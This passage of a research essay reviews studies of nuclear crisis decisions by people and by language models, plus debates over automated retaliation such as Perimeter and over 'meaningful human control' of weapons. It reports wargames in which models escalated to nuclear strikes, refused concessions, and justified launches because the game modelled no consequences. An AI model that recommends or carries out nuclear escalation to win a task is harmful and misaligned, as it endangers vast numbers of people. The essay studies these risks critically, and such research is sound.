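In "Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran" (2017), Sagan and Valentino gave survey respondents a choice resembling President Truman's in 1945. In the scenario, Iran had attacked an American warship and the United States had invaded. The United States could continue the invasion, in which 20,000 American soldiers would die, or try to shock Iran into surrender by dropping a nuclear weapon on the city of Mashhad, killing 100,000 civilians. About 56% of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When Sagan and Valentino raised the expected civilian deaths to 2 million, about 48% still preferred it, which fits the psychic numbing that Slovic describes.

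These results suggest that a president who wanted to use nuclear weapons could not count on public opinion to restrain him, and might even feel public pressure to use them. But the respondents spent only a few minutes on a story written to make nuclear use attractive, and they had no responsibility for the consequences. They were also members of the public, who do not make such decisions.

### Why officials held back

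During the Cold War, senior American officials who might advise on using nuclear weapons took part in many wargames that included possible nuclear war. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, the political scientist Reid Pauly (2018) used declassified records of these games and found that the players decided not to launch nuclear attacks. They wanted to avoid provoking nuclear retaliation, but they also worried about damage to their reputations or thought conventional weapons would be more effective. The Belfer Center's *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons* presents this research as a response to the doubts the surveys had raised.

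Pauly's study is the most encouraging evidence about people, because the players had relevant experience and could talk to one another. It is less clear that moral judgement restrained them. Fear of retaliation and a preference for weapons that work better are both matters of prudence, which a well-informed program could in principle take into account. The concern for reputation is closer to morality, because using nuclear weapons would damage a reputation mainly if other people thought it wrong.

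Players' stated reasons may also leave out some of their motives. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) examines political and military games at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in the 1950s. It recounts that many people at RAND had fled or lived through the Second World War, and that many did not treat nuclear war lightly. As the title suggests, people can make a moral choice while talking only about strategy.

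Pauly's findings do not contradict Weiner and Kütt's, because the Cold War games usually gave players far more time than a president would have after a missile warning. Experienced people may show restraint when they can deliberate, yet decide poorly when they have only 15 minutes. Human judgement is probably a better safeguard against deliberate first use than against a mistaken response to a warning.

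### The first wargames with language models

Two studies from 2024 shaped later research on language models. In the first, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), one model at a time controlled eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, the countries chose from 27 actions that ranged from peace negotiations to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, and started the games from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. Escalation was unpredictable and often sudden, and in rare cases it ended in nuclear use. The most aggressive model was a version of GPT-4 without the later training that uses people's ratings to reward preferred answers.

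In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) partly repeated this experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model trained less thoroughly to avoid harmful answers. They started with the peaceful scenario and changed either the wording or the "temperature", which controls how random the model's output is. When asked to write down strategies for de-escalation before acting, the model had a 57% lower average escalation score and no longer took nuclear actions. Reducing the temperature almost to zero cut the score by 48%.

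Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security work were premature. Their results support a narrower conclusion, that a few words can change how warlike a model's choices look. A model that becomes peaceful when told to think about peace may become aggressive when told to think about winning. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so their results cannot be used to distinguish sensible restraint from giving in.

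The second study from 2024, *Human vs. Machine* by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, is still unusual because it compared models with people. The models played a two-move wargame about a conflict between the United States and China that national security experts had also played. None of the game's 21 possible actions was nuclear. Models and people agreed on about half of the actions and differed systematically on the rest, in ways that varied by model. How aggressive the models were depended on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among the players or asked directly for the team's decision. The simulated discussions contained little real exchange between the players, and telling a model about the players' backgrounds did not reproduce the differences between those players.

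The results of this study are more mixed than later writers sometimes suggest when they cite it as proof that models are much more aggressive than experts. The models it tested are also now several generations old.

### Payne's tournament

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran a more elaborate simulation with newer models. For *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), he had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

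On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave the models descriptions of the actions but not the numbers that ranked them.

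The side that chose the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two actions' numbers, and a large enough lead won the game. The simulation also included accidents. When a model chose a nuclear threat or anything more severe, there was a 5% to 15% chance that its action would turn into a more severe one. Only that model was told about the accident.

Payne reports that in 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in a limited area. Strategic threats, such as threats to destroy cities, occurred in 76%. For each model, the table shows the share of its games in which it reached a given level.

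| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic nuclear threat or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The figures for tactical nuclear use are probably too high. Payne counted every action on his scale from a limited nuclear strike upwards, including two that are threats to attack cities. He notes that such threats came before any nuclear use three times. News reports have made the figures more confusing. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the 95% to threats, while Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* puts tactical use at about 75%.

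The accidents also distort the totals. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, points out that 46 accidents occurred in the 21 games and that Payne's totals include their effects. Of the three strategic nuclear wars, only Gemini's was a deliberate choice. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in the other, and accidents turned both into all-out attacks. Payne says so in the text, but a reader who looks only at the totals would think GPT-5.2 was the most willing of the three models to destroy cities. However, GPT-5.2 had already ordered several nuclear strikes in the second game.

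No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. The most conciliatory action the models chose was to return all forces to their original positions, which accounted for 6.9% of actions.

### How the models explained their choices

The models mostly discussed nuclear weapons as a means to an end. Claude wrote in one game that limited nuclear use would "demonstrate that conventional defeat will not be accepted passively". Gemini threatened to attack population centres. GPT-5.2 more often tried to limit the damage, and described its tactical strikes as "strictly limited to military targets" just before an accident escalated the conflict to strategic war.

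In one scenario, the models were told that the enemy was about to launch a massive nuclear attack and that whoever hesitated would face annihilation. Claude noted that the intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on it might "trigger the very nuclear exchange I'm trying to prevent", and it began by pulling its forces back. Later in the same game, it wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for offensive ones, an insight that Booth and Wheeler call security dilemma sensibility. But recognising an adversary's fear did not reliably lead to restraint. In another game, Claude again recognised a dangerous spiral but responded with multiple nuclear strikes, because it thought that backing down would make it look weak to rivals around the world.

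Gemini received the same warning of an imminent attack in a game against GPT-5.2. Gemini interpreted GPT-5.2's repeated final warnings as cover for a strike and launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn.

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most between scenarios. In the six games it played without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in one and lost every contest with another model. It used them in all eight games with a deadline and won 75%. On the last turn of one such game, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Payne suggests that training with human ratings had given the model a strong preference for restraint, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. OpenAI has not published enough about the training to confirm this.

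The deadlines may explain only part of the models' behaviour. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios that contained them. Two of those scenarios also told the models that their country or government was about to be destroyed, and one stated that success "requires decisive nuclear action", so a model that used nuclear weapons in that scenario was partly following instructions.

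Payne offers two explanations for the weak nuclear taboo in his games. Models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, or the human taboo may seem stronger than it is because few leaders have faced enough pressure to break it. A third explanation, suggested by Princeton scholar Zhao in Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026), is that models may not understand "stakes" as people do.

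The scoring offers a simpler explanation. The more forceful side gained territory, so conceding nearly always meant losing some, and Payne mentions no penalty for civilian deaths. Strategic threats also gained more territory once either side had used a nuclear weapon. The models did not see these rules in full, but they saw the territorial balance after every turn and could learn from it. A human player who wanted to win might well have behaved the same way. War on the Rocks fairly called the study more carefully qualified than most headlines about it, but the qualifications leave open how much the results reflect the models and how much they reflect the game.

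### One model, very different results

Two later studies make it possible to see how much the design matters, because they also tested GPT-5.2.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reduced the crisis to one decision. Nine models advised an imaginary country, Alpha, in the last round of a contest for a resource. Alpha had nuclear weapons and its rival, Beta, did not. A launch would eliminate Beta and win the game with no risk of retaliation. Touchent told the models that Alpha's leaders expected to win, and did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent ran each version 30 times, with Alpha losing, level or already winning.

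GPT-5.2 launched in 93% to 100% of runs, even when Alpha was certain to win without a launch. Claude Opus 4.6, prompted in English, launched in 90% of runs when Alpha was losing but in none when it was level or ahead. The language of the prompt also changed some models' choices. When Alpha was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. But when Touchent added an instruction to the English prompt to do all analysis in English, Sonnet launched in 93% of runs. When the added instruction was to analyse in Japanese, it launched in 37%.

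Touchent also looked for moral terms in Claude Sonnet's English explanations in this case. One of the 13 runs with such terms ended in a launch, compared with 11 of the 17 without them. The moral language may not have caused the restraint, because the model produced the explanation and the decision together.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 76 crisis scenarios written by experts in international relations. In each scenario, the model advised one of the nine nuclear-armed states and could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. Each model answered each version of a question five times, with the options in random order. All eight recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. They recommended threatening nuclear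 use much more often, in 8% to 22% of responses depending on the model.

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's situation | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Leads a nuclear power against a nuclear-armed rival over many turns | 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same, but the side with less territory at the deadline loses | 8 of 8 games |
| Touchent | Makes one move in a game that a launch is certain to win | 93–100% of runs |
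| Jensen and colleagues | Recommends one of five options to a real state in a crisis | Under 2% of responses |

Part of the difference comes from how nuclear use is counted. An average game in Payne's tournament contained about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If models chose nuclear use in 2% of decisions, independently each time, nearly half of such games would include it at least once. At 10%, almost all would. The share of games with nuclear use can therefore be much higher than the share of decisions, even though the behaviour is the same. This does not explain why GPT-5.2 launched almost every time in Touchent's experiment, where it made only one decision. The most likely reason is that the rules made launching the best move.

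The models' advice in the benchmark was also unstable. When a model answered the same question about escalation five times, all five answers matched in only 43% of cases. In 24%, the model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. This difference could reflect bias, but the two states' nuclear policies also differ. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7, but not significantly for the other models.

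A president who saw only one answer would not notice this instability, because the answers might look equally confident on every run. Consistent advice is not necessarily cautious, either. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent advice about escalation but also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of responses.

### When the players know it is a game

Touchent presented the task as an academic game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. The high launch rates therefore show how models play a game that includes nuclear weapons, and a model that plays to win would not necessarily recommend a real strike. In one run, GPT-5.2's stated reasons for launching included that the game did not model any negative consequences.

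The results are still relevant. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but he is concerned that models already advise human strategists. A staff officer who asks a model to compare courses of action may well describe the crisis as a planning exercise, with objectives to achieve and an opponent to defeat. The model could then answer much as it would in a wargame, even though the crisis was real.

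People also know when they are in a simulation. Weiner and Kütt's headset may raise a player's heart rate, but the player knows they can take it off. Sagan and Valentino's respondents knew that the 100,000 deaths they could approve were hypothetical. Officials in Cold War wargames may have been bolder than they would have been in office because the consequences were imaginary, or more cautious because colleagues were watching.

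A more general problem is that nuclear use is common in scenarios but has not happened in war since 1945. *Politically unthinkable*, a 2024 article on Cold War debates about a Soviet first strike, argues that scenarios tend to leave out the political difficulty of crossing the nuclear threshold. A leader would have to persuade colleagues, explain the decision to allies and govern afterwards. Payne's models had no cabinet or allies who could respond, and Touchent's game ended with the launch.

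In one respect, a simulation may be a better test of a language model than of a person. A president in a real crisis would have fears and duties that no experiment can reproduce, but a model used by the president's staff would still receive and produce text. If a test closely matched the wording, documents and instructions of real use, there would be less reason to expect the model to behave differently in a crisis. None of these studies did, and Jensen and colleagues warn that a model set up with its own documents and tools may behave differently from the basic versions they tested. Companies have also released newer models since these studies.

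### What a fair comparison would need

None of the three 2026 experiments included human players, so they cannot show whether models are more or less cautious than people. Comparing their results with Pauly's wargames would be misleading, because the officials in his games faced different crises under different rules and could talk to each other. *Human vs. Machine* comes closest to a proper comparison, but it involved no nuclear weapons.

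A fair test would give people and models the same evidence, time limit and options. Those options would have to include doing nothing, asking for more information and consulting someone. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject all the listed options in a sample of questions, the models did so in 12 of 64 responses about escalation. Across the whole sample, most of the alternatives the models proposed combined listed options or attached conditions to them. Human players would probably also want to be able to reject the listed options.

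To compare how people and language models decide in simulated nuclear crises, researchers should recruit many people with experience of such decisions, because experts disagree. They should ask a model each question repeatedly and in several wordings, because a single answer might be a fluke. They could then compare the spread of its answers with the spread among people. They would also need to count nuclear use in the same way for both, either per decision or per crisis.

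Simulated nuclear crises would be more useful if some questions had a right answer. Few people agree on when a nuclear strike is justified, but a simulation can include both false warnings and real attacks, and its designers know which are which. If it included only false warnings, participants could be right every time by dismissing every alarm, which is also the weakness of the historical record.

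A model is more likely to advise a person than to decide alone, so the experiment should test people advised by a model as well as people and models deciding alone. The researchers would still have to decide how to weigh a mistaken launch against a failure to recognise a real attack before they could say which group judged better.

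## Would automated retaliation deter better or be safer?

Some strategists worry more about failing to answer a real attack than about a mistaken launch. An enemy might be tempted to strike first if it expected to kill a country's leaders, or cut them off from their forces, before they could order retaliation. A machine that retaliated without them would remove that temptation. The Soviet Union came closest to building such a machine, although its system still included people.

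### The Soviet Perimeter system

Perimeter, which Western writers often call "Dead Hand", entered service in the mid-1980s, when Soviet leaders feared that American missiles could reach Moscow within minutes. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it worked. Once someone activated the system, sensors monitored Soviet territory for radiation, ground tremors and changes in air pressure caused by a nuclear explosion. If they detected an explosion, the system checked whether its communications link to the leadership still worked. If the link was down, it treated the leaders as dead and transferred launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. The officer could then send up command rockets, which would fly across the country broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles.

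Writers disagree about how automatic Perimeter was. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, call it an automated "dead man" switch. They cite the journalist David Hoffman, who wrote that it became "ultrafast and automated" once the leadership had given the order. Schwartz and Horowitz call it semi-autonomous because an officer still had to decide. The two descriptions are compatible if they refer to different stages. The system detected explosions and transferred authority automatically, an officer then decided whether to launch, and much of the execution after that was automatic. Hoffman also reported that Soviet planners had considered and rejected a version without the officer.

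It is less clear how much freedom the officer had. He would have been underground, with evidence of nuclear explosions and no contact with his superiors, and he may have had orders to launch in those conditions. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that Russia has an automated system because its leaders do not trust their people to use the weapons. That seems odd, since the design leaves the launch to an officer, but the leaders may have found one hand-picked bunker crew easier to trust than hundreds of missile crews. According to Lowther and McGiffin, Colonel General Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, has said that Perimeter still works and that Russia has improved it. Outsiders cannot tell whether the improved version still includes an officer.

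The best argument for Perimeter is that it could have made Soviet leaders less hasty. Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who had worked on the system, explained this to *Wired* magazine in 2009. A leader who received an ambiguous warning could switch Perimeter on and wait. Nothing would happen if the warning was false, and retaliation would follow a real attack even if he was dead, so he would have less reason to launch on warning. This argument does not require the enemy to know about Perimeter. The Soviet government kept the system secret, so it could not deter other countries.

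### An American version

Lowther and McGiffin, two American specialists in deterrence, argue that new weapons may leave the United States too little time for a human decision. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive. Missiles cut that to 30 minutes or less, and hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre, may shorten it further. They quote a RAND engineer who says a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. Slower cruise missiles that fly low and reflect little radar might arrive without warning and destroy the command posts before the main attack.

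Under their proposal, the president would decide in peacetime how to respond to each kind of attack. An AI system would then detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and send the order. They acknowledge that this goes well beyond Perimeter, because the system would itself assess the attack and select the response.

Their article is more cautious than its title. They offer the AI system as the last of four options. The other three are to build forces that could survive a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and trains, to attack first when intelligence shows that an enemy is about to strike, and to put American missiles close enough to Russia and China that both have a reason to negotiate. They concede that AI has often failed and that a system cannot learn nuclear war by repetition, the way a program learns the board game Go. They also say their primary concern is not which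 option the United States chooses. They returned to the idea in March 2024 in "America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever", published in War on the Rocks.

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, disputes the premise that warning time is shrinking. He points out that over a long distance, Russia's hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives the president more time. Its point of impact is harder to predict, but the president would still know roughly how many weapons were coming. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo can threaten ports, but not the headquarters of Strategic Command, which is inland in Nebraska. Submarines with cruise missiles could threaten Washington, but they could already do so during the Cold War.

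The six-minute figure also depends on distance. A missile flying at five times the speed of sound covers a little over 500 kilometres in six minutes, so the attacker would have to launch it from fairly close by. A submarine could do this. A surprise attack on Washington is a real danger, but it is an old one that earlier governments dealt with by dispersing leaders and command posts.

### A threat that nobody can withdraw

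The argument from deterrence does not depend on warning times having changed. Strategists often explain it with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window should win, because the other driver knows he must swerve to avoid a crash. Leaders can try something similar by making public threats or by giving junior commanders permission to launch. But in both cases a person still has to choose to fire, and an enemy may doubt that anyone would. A computer has no reluctance to fire. Schwartz and Horowitz quote the political scientist Dan Reiter, who wrote that "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

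A simple calculation suggests where this would make the most difference. Let *G* be what an attacker hopes to gain, *L* what it would lose to retaliation, and *p* the chance that retaliation comes. An attacker that weighs expected gains against expected losses will hold back if

*p* × *L* > *G*.

If an attacker would lose a hundred times more from retaliation than it could gain from attacking, any chance of retaliation above 1% is enough to deter it. A country that has just lost several cities would be far more than 1% likely to retaliate, so making retaliation certain would add little deterrence. A country would be much less likely to start a nuclear war over a limited conflict abroad, so automation could greatly increase the chance that it would carry out a threat to do so. Automation therefore helps most with threats that would otherwise be hardest to believe, including threats by an aggressor.

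However, *p* may be low even for an attack on the homeland if the attacker thinks it can prevent retaliation by killing the leaders or cutting their communications. Lowther and McGiffin, like Perimeter's designers, were concerned with this case.

### The Estonia experiment

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether people find automated threats more convincing. Their participants read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, he had announced that Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if they detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and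 American intelligence had confirmed his order, and in the second, the automated system was on.

Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times. The first two samples came from the British public, and each person read one version. The third consisted of 117 Members of Parliament (MPs), who read both versions in random order. The table compares responses to the automated threat with responses to the human one.

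| | Public, September 2023 (800 people) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060 people) | MPs, October 2024 (117 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference (about 39% for both) |
| Willingness to cross the line | Lower | No significant difference | Support 9 percentage points lower |
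| Estimated chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake | Over 13 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

The 12.3 points are a difference between average estimates of a probability, while the nine points are a difference in the share of MPs who would support military action. Nine percentage points of 117 MPs is about ten people. In the first survey, 20% of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed military action, compared with 10.9% of those who read about the human one. But 42% to 47% of participants supported military action, depending on the version they read.

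In a later article, Schwartz and Horowitz call these effects "meaningful but modest", and they are also inconsistent. The public found the automated threat more believable, but it clearly made people less willing to fight only in the first survey. The MPs were less willing to fight, although they did not find the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when they could not bargain with a computer, or may have found it easier to justify backing down to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them. Chance could also have produced some of the pattern, given such a small sample.

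Contrary to the researchers' predictions, the automated threat did not make the public see Russia as more threatening or support military spending more strongly, perhaps because opinion was already so hostile after any nuclear threat. An aggressor might therefore face less political backlash for automation than the researchers had expected.

The results give limited support to Lowther and McGiffin, because the aggressor in the scenario uses automation to keep what it has conquered, whereas Lowther and McGiffin want to deter an attack on the United States. Schwartz and Horowitz write that their findings do "not at all" suggest that states should adopt such systems, because automation could raise the risk of nuclear war and raises serious ethical questions. They present the findings as a warning that other states may be tempted to adopt them.

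### Would it launch by mistake?

The risk of error depends heavily on what triggers the system. None of the historical false alarms involved a nuclear explosion, so none would have met Perimeter's conditions. In this respect, a system that waits for explosions is safer than a president who launches on warning. Lowther and McGiffin's system would respond to an attack still on its way, so it would be exposed to every kind of false warning that human officers have faced. The imaginary Russian system over Estonia would be riskier still, since a misidentified aircraft could start a nuclear war.

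Perimeter's conditions are not foolproof either. A single bomb in Moscow, set off by terrorists or delivered by an accidental launch, could both register as a nuclear explosion and destroy the link to the leadership. An officer might wonder why there had been only one explosion, but a program would check the number of explosions only if it had been written to do so.

An automated system could prevent some attacks and still make nuclear war more likely overall. Suppose that the chance of a deliberate attack is 1 in 1,000 each year and that automation would halve it. The system would then prevent one attack every 2,000 years on average, so it would have to launch by mistake less often than that to be worth having. Nobody could establish such a low error rate from experience. Perimeter has existed for about 40 years, and a system that launched by mistake once every 14 years on average would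 have about a one-in-twenty chance of going 40 years without a mistaken launch. Engineers can test the parts and simulate attacks, but the results would depend on how accurately they had imagined a nuclear war.

Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key difficulty. It also notes that American Patriot air defence systems shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 with human operators in the loop. Supporters of automation can fairly cite this as evidence that a human operator does not guarantee safety, but it also shows how badly a military system can err in a real war.

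O'Brien adds that an enemy would feed false data to the sensors before a war and attack the sensors and communications once it began. A Go program always has accurate data on where the pieces are, but a nuclear command system would have to sort true reports from false ones. This is a particular problem for a system like Perimeter, because a lost communications link is one of its conditions for launching. If a cyberattack or an ordinary breakdown cut the link, only the explosion sensors would be left to prevent a mistaken launch.

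Hackers could try to trigger an automated retaliation system to start a war between two other countries, or an enemy could try to disable it before attacking. Even the suspicion that someone could disable it would undermine the certainty of retaliation that is supposed to justify the system. Human command systems are vulnerable to hacking too, but an officer who receives a strange order can telephone someone to check it.

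### Reconsideration and bluff

A leader who wants the full benefit of an irrevocable threat has to give up any means of stopping it. If he keeps a way to switch the system off, an enemy may expect him to use it, and the threat again depends on a human decision. Without an off switch, nobody can stop a launch after learning that the triggering explosion was an accident or that the enemy wants to surrender.

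In their second survey, Schwartz and Horowitz removed a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, because a real system might well include an override. The difference in people's willingness to fight was then no longer significant. This fits the idea that a possible override weakens the threat, though the change between the surveys could also be due to chance.

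The speed of automated retaliation would make it harder to reconsider. Schwartz and Horowitz mention the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped to wipe about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. The market recovered, unlike a city destroyed by nuclear weapons. The danger is greater if both sides automate, because giving up the ability to back down, like throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken, works only if the other side can still back down.

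An enemy also has to believe that the system exists. Outsiders would have great difficulty verifying this, because a government will not publish source code that an enemy could search for weaknesses. Leaders also usually dislike giving up control, which is a reason to suspect a bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz answer that the claim could still be plausible from a leader who is losing a war or distrusts his army, and that even a moderate chance that it is true may make others hesitate. But if a moderate chance is enough, a government can get some of the benefit by bluffing, which weakens the case for building a real system and accepting its risks.

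### Do submarines already meet the need?

An attacker could not count on preventing retaliation as long as some missile submarines were safely at sea. O'Brien proposes that the United States give its submarines letters of last resort, as Britain does, and add mobile command posts and in-flight refuelling for the president's aircraft. These measures would keep retaliation possible after an attack on Washington without leaving any decision to a computer. They would also let a president wait when a warning is ambiguous, which is the benefit Yarynich claimed for Perimeter.

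Schwartz and Horowitz also think stronger retaliatory forces are the surest protection against automated threats. Lowther and McGiffin list them as their first option, but object that such a policy means accepting many American deaths in the first strike, the possible loss of the leadership and damage to the nuclear forces. But retaliating faster would not stop the missiles already in flight, so automation would not save most of those people either.

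The strongest reply is that submarines may not stay hidden. McGuire told ChinaTalk that AI will be able to pick out faint traces of a submarine from huge amounts of sensor data, and that the United States cannot count on hiding its submarines even for the next 5 to 10 years. Pranay Vaddi did not think AI was close to making the oceans transparent, but he said that even a 10% increase in the risk to submarines might change how the United States deploys its forces. If McGuire is right, launching quickly will become more important and the argument for automation will become stronger. But an attacker would still have to find and destroy nearly all the submarines at about the same time. McGuire would not cancel the new submarines, and he would leave the first decision to the president because he thinks automating it would add a substantial risk for very little benefit.

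Automation would be more tempting for a state without nuclear forces that could survive a first strike. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law calls for an automatic and immediate strike if an enemy attack endangers its command system. The law does not make clear whether a machine or officers with standing orders would launch the strike.

### Machines that only advise

Two milder proposals would leave the launch decision to people. In one, Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation wants AI to predict how an adversary would react to American actions. In his invented example, planners consider destroying a Chinese naval base with conventional weapons. The model gives a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat this forecast as one input among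 several. Peters argues that if AI can predict such reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it.

The condition is hard to check. Forecasters test a claim of 10% by counting how often the event occurs across many similar cases, but there have been no wars of this kind between nuclear powers. The format could also mislead a hurried reader, who might notice the 68% and miss that the two nuclear outcomes add up to 12%. Soviet intelligence tried something similar in the early 1980s with VRYAN, a program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Its operators gave it selected data that tended to confirm Soviet fears, which biased its results in the same direction. An adversary could also try to deceive such a model by planting false information about its own leaders. Forecasting does not guarantee caution either. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence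 under nuclear pressure* reports that the language models in Payne's tournament forecast their opponent's move on every turn, and nearly every game still escalated.

Sankaran's program, which would produce arguments that an alarm was false, addresses a different problem. He cites the physicist Richard Garwin's complaint that the warning system leaves the decision-maker "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors". Sankaran wants a second opinion based on more than a technical reading of the evidence, rather than faster processing.

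During a NATO exercise in 1983, Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force general, saw evidence that some Soviet forces were going on alert and recommended that American forces not respond in kind. A later intelligence review called this "a fortuitous, if ill-informed, decision". The Soviet alert was real, so a program that checked only for faulty sensors would have found no error. To give Perroots better grounds for restraint, it would have had to account for the possibility that Soviet leaders might be frightened of the exercise.

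Every alarm in the historical record was false, so the program's designers would need to add simulated attacks to its training and test whether its case for a false alarm became weaker in scenarios where an attack was under way. If it argued just as strongly every time, officers would soon learn to ignore it. An enemy planning a surprise attack would also have a strong reason to hack the program and make its case for a false alarm more convincing.

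Even so, a mistake by this program would probably do less harm than a mistake by an automated launch system. If the program wrongly led a president to wait, submarines could still retaliate, but nobody could recall missiles launched by mistake.

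## What does "meaningful human control" require of systems that inform a nuclear decision?

Sankaran's program, like nearly every use of AI that officials have proposed for nuclear command, would leave the decision to a person. Supporters of meaningful human control ask whether that person would still determine the outcome. They developed the doctrine for weapons that find and attack their own targets, so it needs some adaptation to apply to systems that only give advice.

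### From Article 36 to Geneva

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns against harm from weapons, began using the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It argued that most people would reject both a machine that used force without human control and a person who pressed a "fire" button whenever a computer said to, without understanding the situation. The word "meaningful" was meant to rule out the second case. The organisation's early papers asked that whoever launches an attack should know why the system has suggested a target and what the weapon will do there, take a deliberate step to start the attack, and answer for the result.

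*Meaningful Human Control as an Exceptional Concept* (Kakko, 2022) describes a simple case in which a person at a screen can only press "yes" or "no" to a trained system's suggestions. Without any other information, the person has no reason to doubt the suggestions and will accept them, so the system determines what happens even though a human makes every decision.

Soon after 2013, states led by France moved the debate from the UN Human Rights Council to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. Since 2017 they have discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). They found much to disagree about in the human role alone. Kakko reproduces a 2018 chart with six qualifiers, including "meaningful",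 "appropriate" and "sufficient", and eight nouns, including "control", "judgment" and "supervision", which together make 48 possible phrases.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) settled provisionally on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under this standard, for example, the people responsible for a weapon should be able to anticipate and limit its effects, and the weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention. A later draft required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supported these requirements, and its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes adequate predictability and reliability as essential to meaningful control.

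The group adopted its final report in September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the report still affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes, and the final version omits all four technical requirements and a reference to ethics.

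*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that 163 states backed negotiations on a treaty in a UN General Assembly committee in October 2026. Supporters wanted the review conference in November to give a mandate for negotiating one, but it instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. The campaigner Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate". The expert group will recommend later whether the instrument should be legally binding.

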